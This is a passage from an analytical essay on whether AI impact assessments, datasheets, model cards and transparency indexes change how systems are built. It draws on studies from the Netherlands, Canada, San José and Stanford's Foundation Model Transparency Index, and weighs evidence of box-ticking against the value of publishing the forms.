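The company also funded the research, and outsiders can't check the counts because the answers contain trade secrets. This gives some reason to discount the reported successes. The company's role makes the complaints more believable, though, since an employer gains little from publishing them. Ashar and colleagues admit that assessments "do not always deliver organizational momentum and solutions".

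The reported obstacles concern methods, infrastructure and resources. On methods, teams didn't know how to measure fairness for their system or how bad a result had to be before they should act. Some systems had to assemble their content within a tenth of a second, which limited the analyses a team could run. The infrastructure problems included missing or poor data, and old systems that a team had inherited in a reorganisation and didn't fully understand. A team might also find that its problem started in another team's system, and have little influence over when that team would fix it.

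The complaints about resources are the most telling. Teams often lacked the time and engineers to run the tests that the company's own guidance recommended. They also struggled to put work identified in the assessment ahead of other commitments, especially before the company made it an official priority. Clearer questions and better guidance could help a team that doesn't know how to test for fairness, but not one that knows which test it needs and has nobody free to run it.

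### Fifteen assessments in the Netherlands

In 2023, Utrecht University and a Dutch government IT unit guided fifteen organisations through the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which the university had written for the interior ministry. It is a list of legal, ethical and technical questions that a group discusses and answers. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Eight of the fifteen assessments took place at municipalities, and others at the tax authority, the military police and the education inspectorate.

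The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for an introduction and an evaluation. Sessions had three to twenty participants. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight, because very small groups had nobody to challenge the answers and large groups included people with little to contribute. One participant had "been told to attend" without understanding why. When an outside company had built the algorithm, its developers helped by explaining how it worked, though several pointed out that they would have to bill the client for their time.

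Six people meeting for five hours use 30 hours of staff time, none of it spent running tests. In some cases, the data's quality or the algorithm's performance needed further investigation, but participants often had time to discuss these only in the abstract. The two teams of facilitators disagreed about whether this was a problem. The IT unit would have liked to go deeper, while the university team thought that the organisation itself should investigate and that the sessions could prompt it to do so.

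Straatman and colleagues don't identify any algorithm that an organisation altered or stopped as a result of the pilot. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because they collected feedback soon after the sessions and the university didn't normally have access to the completed forms. In some cases, the discussion raised ethical objections so serious that the group had to take the case back to the people responsible, even though it had found no breach of fundamental rights. That is the closest the pilot came to a documented consequence, but Straatman and colleagues don't say what those people decided. In other sessions, participants listed actions for later.

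The timing also made changes less likely. Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or were using, so the assessment mostly checked whether they had dealt with the risks. A municipality that discovers at this stage that it has the wrong data has to pay for the work twice.

Participants liked the process, including those who were sceptical at first. But they or their organisations had volunteered, and too few municipalities applied, so the organisers had to widen the invitation. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on volunteers probably made the feedback more favourable and kept out the most controversial algorithms. The university was also reporting on its own form. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a later journal article on the same assessments, discloses that the ministry paid for them and that the authors' employer ran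 sessions.

In *FRAIA in Action* (2024), an interview from the Government of the Netherlands, Straatman says the assessment often remains a "one-off exercise" and points to Rotterdam as a better example. The city screens every algorithm to decide whether it needs the full assessment, and someone has to sign off the results and answer for them. Making someone responsible sounds sensible, since an action list without an owner is easy to forget. Straatman gives no figures on what Rotterdam's officials have changed or refused to sign.

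### Why the answers are thin

The person who signs the form can act only on the information in it, and there may be very little. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people at a large technology company to answer the 51 questions in the datasheets template about a dataset they had recently worked with. The researchers got eleven usable datasheets, only one of which was consistently detailed.

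When a question also asked them to describe or explain, most participants answered only the first part. One was asked whether and how the team would maintain older versions of the dataset, and replied only "Yes". Five said in some form that there were no tasks their data shouldn't be used for. Another participant guessed that a minimal datasheet would "still be okay", which was reasonable because no one was going to reject it.

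Heger and colleagues interviewed everyone before and after, and the interviews suggest several reasons for the short answers. The most obvious is that the company rewarded other work. "My job is to ship stuff," one participant said. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Participants also wrote for themselves, leaving out definitions a stranger would need. They mostly wanted to use datasheets to check whether they had permission to use data, and didn't connect the questions with the harm the data might do.

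Many participants also didn't know the answers. At a large company, one team collects the data, another cleans it and a third trains a model on it, so an engineer on the third team may not know whether anyone asked for consent. Participants who got stuck tended to leave the answer blank or write that they were unsure. Some looked through existing documents, but only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Ten of the fourteen had also chosen data that the company collects continuously, although the template is meant for fixed datasets. When asked about the collection period, one of them noted that collection had begun when the company was founded.

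This gives reason to doubt that a question will prompt an engineer to investigate. It also limits what we can conclude from Boyd's experiment, because most of these eleven datasheets would have given the engineers in it far less to notice.

Heger and colleagues rightly say their study isn't an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions in a Word document after the data existed, and left out the advice on when to answer each question and how to adapt the list. The exercise was unpaid and no release depended on it. The study shows what people write when a form has no consequences, which is useful because some companies use forms that way.

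One team at the company had already created its own short datasheet without an outside questionnaire. The team had built a model on a dataset and later found that nobody had recorded where the data came from, which made otherwise useful data unusable. After that, it began recording only the origin of its data in a text file next to the code.

People may admit more when someone asks them the questions in person. Tacoma, Mulder and colleagues (2024), in *A Thought-provoking Question Matrix to Guide the Development of Foundation-Model-based Applications*, put their questions to developers in hour-long interviews, one at each of three Dutch media organisations that were building applications on general-purpose models. The developers could easily explain what the application was for and why they had picked a particular model, but they were much less sure how they would measure its performance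 or which tasks it wasn't meant for. Some realised as they spoke that their team had never discussed these things, and one said that "maybe these are questions that we should take into the organization".

Respondents might have left a written form blank at that point. But Tacoma and colleagues had designed the questions themselves and spoke to only a handful of people. They don't report whether any of the three organisations later chose a measure or ran a test.

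### From a finding to a product change

Even a full and honest answer changes a product only if the people who decide what goes into it act on the answer. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies whose job was to find and reduce the harms of AI products. The paper gives no figure for how often these people got a product changed, and the interviewees often didn't know what happened after they handed over their results.

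In the interviews, work tended to stop after a problem had been measured, because ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring disrupts a product team little, whereas a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature. At one company, an ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system that engineers used to compare versions of a product. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said. At a company with a well-defined release process, a scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

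The same scientist described an ethics review that changed a generative AI product before release. The ethics team proposed limits on certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit one feature that it was keen to sell, and released it as planned, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Formal release reviews seem to have helped. At the companies with the most developed processes, product teams had to submit risk assessments, performance results and other documents before each release. Some senior managers read them closely enough to question whether the team had picked its most flattering data. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and let the team postpone others. The weakness is that a team under pressure can keep postponing those other changes.

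Legal requirements had even more influence. One participant said a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also got their way more often when they could present a harm as a flaw in the product, or when the press had already found it. A project manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if the fix would hurt the product and the problem posed no legal risk in the near future. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can ship.

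A question on a form is therefore more likely to lead to a change if a law backs it or if the harm would also annoy customers. A question about a small group of users with no legal claim will probably be answered without leading to a change. The interviews took place in 2023, before most of the EU's AI Act applied and before California's law existed, so ethics staff may now win more of these arguments, at least on subjects those laws cover. Ahlawat and colleagues also heard only one side, and a product manager might have described some of the rejected fixes as badly designed or as solving a problem that users didn't have.

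### Outside assessors at two organisations

If product teams give thin answers and make the final decision on fixes, one option is to have outsiders ask the questions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They call it assurance, a term from accounting, because the assessor examines how an organisation built a system as well as how the system performs, and recommends improvements during the assessment.

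The assessor first works out who led, designed, built and installed the system, who uses it and who is affected by it. The assessor then interviews people in each role, with different questions for each, and collects the data, code, models and documents. Every stage of the project, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, is graded on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Each topic gets one grade for the process and one for the outcome. For example, a team could get a good process grade for studying how staff do a task today, but a bad outcome grade because the AI system doesn't fit into their work. The lowest outcome grade on that topic means the existing way of working is better in every relevant respect, so an assessment can conclude that the organisation shouldn't use the system at all.

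Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool for labelling business documents, and seven people, including three users, about a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance.

The interviews revealed problems that a team might not report on a form. The document tool existed largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it, and its designer spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". Those staff disliked it in testing, and the firm never put it into use. At the housing agency, one user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way of finding out.

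The firm had already abandoned the document tool when Kim and colleagues arrived, so they were explaining a known failure, which is much easier than finding a fatal mistake in a project that is still under way. They argue that an assessment at the idea stage would have made the failure less expensive. That is plausible, but at that stage the managers would still have wanted their AI project. The researchers had also used interviews about this tool to design the grading scale they applied to it, so the scale was bound to fit.

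More seriously, these trials relied only on what people said, without the data, performance results or documents that the method calls for. An outsider who interviews several people separately can compare their accounts, which is better than having one team fill in a form. But comparing accounts doesn't verify them, and the part of the method that would check the answers remains untested.

Six experts in auditing and governance mostly thought the method was sound and easy for professionals to learn. They mainly doubted whether any organisation would agree to it. One couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for an outside assessment, given that internal staff know the business better. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the research, and such firms could earn money from a new market in assurance.

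Kim and colleagues say their evidence is preliminary, and that a true test would require randomly assigning the method, helping organisations carry out the recommendations, and tracking whether the systems improved. They didn't randomly assign the method or track the results, so it isn't known whether the housing agency gave its staff the information they lacked.

### Cameras in San José

Neither Carnegie Mellon trial included people affected by the AI systems, such as those applying for housing help. An assessment in San José, California, started with residents. In July 2023 the city council told its staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a municipal vehicle that periodically drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, dumped rubbish, blocked bicycle lanes, tents and vehicles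 that people were living in.

The city's digital privacy office worked with AIMLab, part of the research institute Data & Society, to consult community organisations. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the detections to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. Residents wanted to know whether the purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also pointed out that high rents and long waiting lists for shelters had led people to live in vehicles.

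Young and Kneese don't describe a form that the city had filled in earlier, so the case isn't evidence that a form missed these concerns. It does show how hard they would be to record in a form's usual fields. A developer could report how accurately the software recognised a lived-in vehicle, by day and night and for every type of vehicle, without addressing the residents' question of what would happen to the person inside. Greater accuracy might even make the outcome worse for that person. A good question about intended use would come closer to addressing this, but the developer might not know what the city planned to do with the results.

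During the assessment, *The Guardian* published a front-page article about the cameras, and the public reacted fiercely. The city then dropped its aim of detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

This is a clear case of a redesign, and Young and Kneese give the newspaper much of the credit for it. Their account is more convincing because they helped run the assessment and had reason to claim the credit themselves. The assessment seems to have given the city a better goal, and the article gave it a reason to adopt that goal quickly. Nobody can say whether the city would have made the same change without the article, since the city had always intended to use the residents' views before deciding on wider use.

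City staff told the researchers that an assessment held in public, or published earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the article. Young and Kneese therefore recommend more openness, and also suggest direct access to senior officials and closer ties with journalists and campaigners. But they recognise that assessors usually need the cooperation of the organisation they are assessing, which may be less willing to let them in if it expects them to brief a reporter.

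## What completed questionnaires and model cards contain

Canadian departments have to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can study them, but there are few. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board. The *Globe* also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry one out. The total was five in 2022, 18 when The Conversation published *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, and 22 by August 2024.

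It is hard to say how far this falls short of full compliance because there is no public count of the systems that need an assessment. According to Bitar and colleagues, another federal agency had documented over 300 AI projects across the government in 2019–20, but many may have been experiments or unrelated to decisions about people. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and 44% were still in development. Some kinds of system, such as meeting transcription tools, don't need an assessment, so 409 is not the right total to compare with 22.

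In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa suggested making the gaps easy to find by having the register link to each system's assessment. She notes that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are". The fields that Das and colleagues list don't include such a link. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed publishing an annual summary of departments' compliance reports, which would also help.

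Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials who run the process, told Kaye that the published forms had improved over five years but varied in quality. He thought they tended to be more robust when a department worked with the Secretariat's team, which is optional.

### An employment insurance form

The Government of Canada has published the form for the Level I model, one of its two employment insurance models. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected record from an employer, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model analyzes old claims and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and let officers concentrate on the others.

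The most specific answer on the form is about claimants' economic interests. The team rated the impact as little or none because the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. They said the worst case is that the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant is entitled to a higher benefit. This is a good answer by the standards of these forms, because it gives a figure and describes a specific error and who it would harm.

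The 90% figure could still mean two different things. Suppose the model marks 100,000 claims as "no change". If 90% of those claims needed no change, the department would close 10,000 claims by mistake, and some of those claimants would be owed money. But the 90% could instead be the share of all claims needing no change that the model finds. In that case, the other 10% go to an officer, who wastes a few minutes on each, and we don't know how many underpaid people had their claims closed. A better question would be "Of the claims that the model closes, how many should have led to a higher payment, and how much money was involved?"

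The rest of the form is much less specific. The team pasted the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog so that officers can attend to critical tasks, into six boxes. It is a fair answer to the question about public benefits, but the team also used it to explain why the effects on people would be brief, why their rights would hardly be affected, and why there would be little impact on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. The team used a shorter passage about officers' workload twice, to explain the effects on claimants' health and on the natural environment.

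Some of the answers are also difficult to reconcile with each other.

| One answer | Another answer on the same form |
|---|---|
| There are no trade-offs between claimants' interests and the programme's objectives | In the worst case, the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant should get more |
| The algorithm will not be difficult to interpret or explain | The system can't produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations |
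| The system will interface with other IT systems | The information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other system |

There may be innocent explanations. For example, the team might have meant that it could explain the method in general but not the result for a particular claim. Still, a reviewer who read the whole form would probably have asked about all three. The directive requires no expert review at Level I, so nobody outside the department had to review the form.

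The department also has to publish a general explanation of the system, including the criteria for evaluating the data and the main factors behind a decision. When the form asked for the criteria, the team answered that it had applied a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to data from the employment insurance systems. This answer gives the technique and the data source, but none of the factors that lead the model to predict "no change". When describing how it removes people's identities from the data, the team wrote only "Create a primary key". A primary key is a unique label for each database record, and adding one doesn't by itself remove names.

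*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a related complaint about another Canadian form, for a tool that assesses employee reviews. The form begins with yes-or-no questions that leave no room to elaborate, and it covers only the general type of training data. It also asks whether there are documented processes for unexpected effects, but doesn't require any details of the design that might cause them. Some of this criticism is out of date, since the 2025 revision added text boxes about whether the data is representative. The employment insurance form had many text boxes, but the team filled several with the same paragraph, which suggests that adding text boxes has limited benefit.

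### What developers publish about their models

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* argues that model cards have the opposite fault to Canada's forms because they focus too much on technical details and too little on a system's effects. Many model cards lack even the technical details. Oreamuno and colleagues found that only 21,902 of the 55,280 models (40%) on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had a non-empty card in July 2022.

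That count is more than four years old, and it gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of companies use. The survey also counted a card as non-empty however little it contained. It shows that developers often skip a voluntary form, but it isn't a good guide to what the makers of the most important models disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better guide to those companies. (A foundation model is roughly a general-purpose model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports on their practices. Six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, had no such report, so the researchers searched for public information, with some help from AI agents whose findings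 they checked by hand.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six |

The 2025 scores varied widely, from 95 points for IBM to 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

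The companies were much more open about some subjects than others.

| Subject | Example of what an indicator covers | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The five largest sources of public datasets | Very little, making it one of the most opaque topics |
| Capabilities | Test results from before release, published at release | Usually something |
| Risks and limitations | Evaluations of risks before release | Usually something |
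| Reproducing the tests | The code and prompts that outsiders would need | Often too little to repeat the tests |
| Overlap between training and test data | How much the two overlap | Nothing adequate from any company |

The last row is the most worrying because, without knowing the overlap, a customer can't tell how much of a good result is memorization. This makes the results that companies publish most readily hard to interpret. In the 2025 edition, the researchers merged limitations and risks into one category, so a company can earn points for its work on weapons or cyberattacks without telling a customer much about where the model makes ordinary mistakes.

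### Whether companies have become more secretive

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 may partly reflect changes other than a decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the researchers rewrote the indicators. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored very badly, and some companies that had submitted a report in 2024 didn't in 2025.

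The new companies can't explain the whole decline, because six companies scored in both years got lower scores. The drops averaged 15.5 points and ranged from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Mistral's score is hard to interpret because the researchers had to find the information themselves in 2025. A company that keeps the same policies but stops cooperating could lose points because the researchers overlook something. That doesn't matter much to a customer, who would have the same trouble finding the information.

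In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted. In 2025 it didn't, though it was one of the three highest scorers and had improved greatly since 2023. A change in the set of indicators can't explain that omission. Counting the facts that companies disclosed in one edition and withheld in the next would measure the trend better than the overall score does.

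The Index also provides some evidence that asking questions changes what companies do. In 2024, when the researchers first requested reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for answering. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power their models had needed. So many companies probably would not have published all of this within months if nobody had asked.

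However, this is a change in what companies publish, which can be very different from a change in how they build models. An engineer may only have to look up a training run's energy use to disclose it. Disclosing the overlap between training and test data takes extra work, because the developer has to measure it first. No company earned the point for that indicator in 2025, but it was new and companies had little time to respond. The next edition should show whether any of them start measuring the overlap.

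The scores also vary with a company's customers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models, such as data and computing. Business customers may insist on answers before they sign a contract. But these companies might also have less to hide, perhaps because they face fewer copyright disputes over their data, or they may see openness as a way to compete with better-known rivals. The researchers could learn more by asking which disclosures began after a customer request.

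New laws may not raise Index scores much. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than the others, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. Most of what they enter about training data in the EU's documentation form goes to regulators and stays confidential. The AI Office could learn a great deal from it, but it doesn't raise Index scores, which depend on public information.

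### What the forms can and can't show

A completed form is good evidence of which questions a team answered and how specifically. Researchers could measure this across all of Canada's published assessments without access to the systems themselves. They could count the answers that contain a number, a named group of people or a test, use software to find paragraphs that appear in more than one box, and look for contradictions like those on the employment insurance form.

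With more forms, researchers could look for signs of gaming. If Canadian departments were exaggerating their answers to reach the mitigation score that earns the 15% deduction, unusually many projects would score just above that threshold and few just below. That pattern would be stronger evidence of gaming among projects that the deduction would move down a level. Two dozen forms are too few for this test, particularly since the available points have changed between versions.

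The employment insurance form gives the project's phase as "implementation" but has no date, so a reader can't tell whether the team completed it before or after making the important decisions. Bitar and colleagues found in 2022 that the directive was unclear about when departments had to release their forms, and recommended requiring publication before a system goes live.

Reading the answers can't establish whether they are true. The 90% figure for the employment insurance model might come from a careful test on thousands of recent claims or from an optimistic slide by the model's developers. A reader would need the test report, and preferably the data, to find out. The Index has a similar limit because it awards points for disclosure. A company that published a terrible test result could score higher than one that did well but didn't publish its result, so IBM's 95 points don't show that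 its models are safer than Anthropic's.

The forms are also poor evidence of whether answering them changed anything. The employment insurance team wrote that staff would check a random sample of the claims marked "no change". The form doesn't show whether the team had planned this sensible safeguard from the beginning, added it because of a question about risk, or copied it from another project.

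Readers could more easily tell whether a questionnaire changed the engineering if departments published the design-stage version of their form as well as the final one. Suppose a team wrote at the design stage that it had no plans to compare results for men and women, then reported before launch that it had done so and found a gap. The team must have added the comparison to its plan after completing the first form. Readers still couldn't be sure that the form was the reason, but they would know which period to look into and whom to ask.

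### Box-ticking, and a reply

Critics often dismiss documents like these as box-ticking. Das and colleagues make a more careful criticism of Canada's AI register. They warn that it could become a "performative compliance exercise" that offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people could find out that a system exists without learning enough to challenge it.

Das and colleagues examined how each entry dealt with people, procedures and uncertainty. Some entries openly described a system as a pilot or an experiment. Others made the system seem reliable without much support. For example, the entry for a tool that checks the identity documents of people applying for a social insurance number uses only the phrase "when certain criteria are met" to cover the cases the tool can't handle. Many entries didn't mention errors, and few explained how staff learn to recognise a wrong output.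 Nearly a quarter didn't specify the system's data. Das and colleagues argue that leaving out uncertainty puts the responsibility on employees, who have to deal with failures that the entries don't acknowledge.

Departments may not deserve all the blame for the omissions. The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's capabilities, data sources and results, but none is for error rates or staff training, so a department that trains its staff very well could easily leave that out of its entry. Das and colleagues accept that they studied how departments describe their systems, not how well the systems work. They also didn't measure how consistently different readers would have classified the entries. Their study is therefore a strong argument for adding questions to the register, but weaker evidence that the officials who filled it in treated it as a formality.

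Canada's assessments have many more questions, and the employment insurance form shows clear signs of box-ticking, above all the paragraph that appears in six boxes. The mitigation section is weaker evidence of box-ticking, because the team answered "no" to 14 of its 34 yes-or-no questions, more than a team that only wanted to look good would have. Among other things, the team admitted that it hadn't analysed the data for differences by gender and other characteristics, had no way for users to give feedback, and had consulted nobody outside the government.

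These admissions made no difference to what the team had to do, though. The project was at the lowest level even without a deduction, so more mitigation points couldn't have reduced its duties. A project just above a boundary would be a better test of candour.

Defenders of publication reply that even a poor answer gives outsiders something to contest. What seems to be the same employment insurance model also appears in the register, and the part of the entry that Das and colleagues quote describes it as "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". That description is hard to contest. But a claimant's lawyer can learn from the assessment that the model can wrongly close the claim of somebody who is owed money, that it can't give reasons, and that staff check a sample. The lawyer can request the results of those checks and ask how claimants would discover the mistake.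 The department promises to recalculate if a claimant asks about a file, but somebody who doesn't know about an underpayment has no reason to ask.

Critics can also use a vague answer when there is a rule to compare it with. The department had to explain its criteria but named only a technique, so a lawyer could argue that it hadn't met the requirement. Bitar and colleagues thought that a department's stated reasons for automating could help when a court reviews whether it treated people fairly.

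William Tao, the immigration lawyer who relies on these forms, and others had tried with little success to get the government's analyses of how its systems treat different groups. Then the immigration department published one along with its assessment of a tool that sorts young people's work permit applications. Tao, who had criticised the assessment process, called the disclosure "unheard of". This is good evidence that publication can give outsiders information they couldn't get otherwise. Kaye doesn't report that Tao's clients won a case because of the disclosure, or that the department changed the tool.

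The reply also depends on somebody having the time and knowledge to read the forms. Immigration lawyers deal with the same systems every week, and their clients may pay them to understand how those systems work. An unemployed person owed a small sum from an old claim probably won't look up the assessment or hire anyone to do so. The most useful readers may therefore be journalists, whose coverage helped change the project in San José, or organisations that represent many claimants.

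An answer is also easier to contest when other documents are available. On the employment insurance form, the team wrote that it had a documented process for testing its data for bias, but that this wasn't public. It answered "no" to every question about whether its supporting information was publicly available. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed dropping the requirement that departments release the source code of these systems, on the grounds that no other government software has to meet it. But other government software doesn't usually help decide how much money an unemployed person receives. Publishing the test report would be more useful to most critics than publishing the code, because they could check the 90% figure without running the model.
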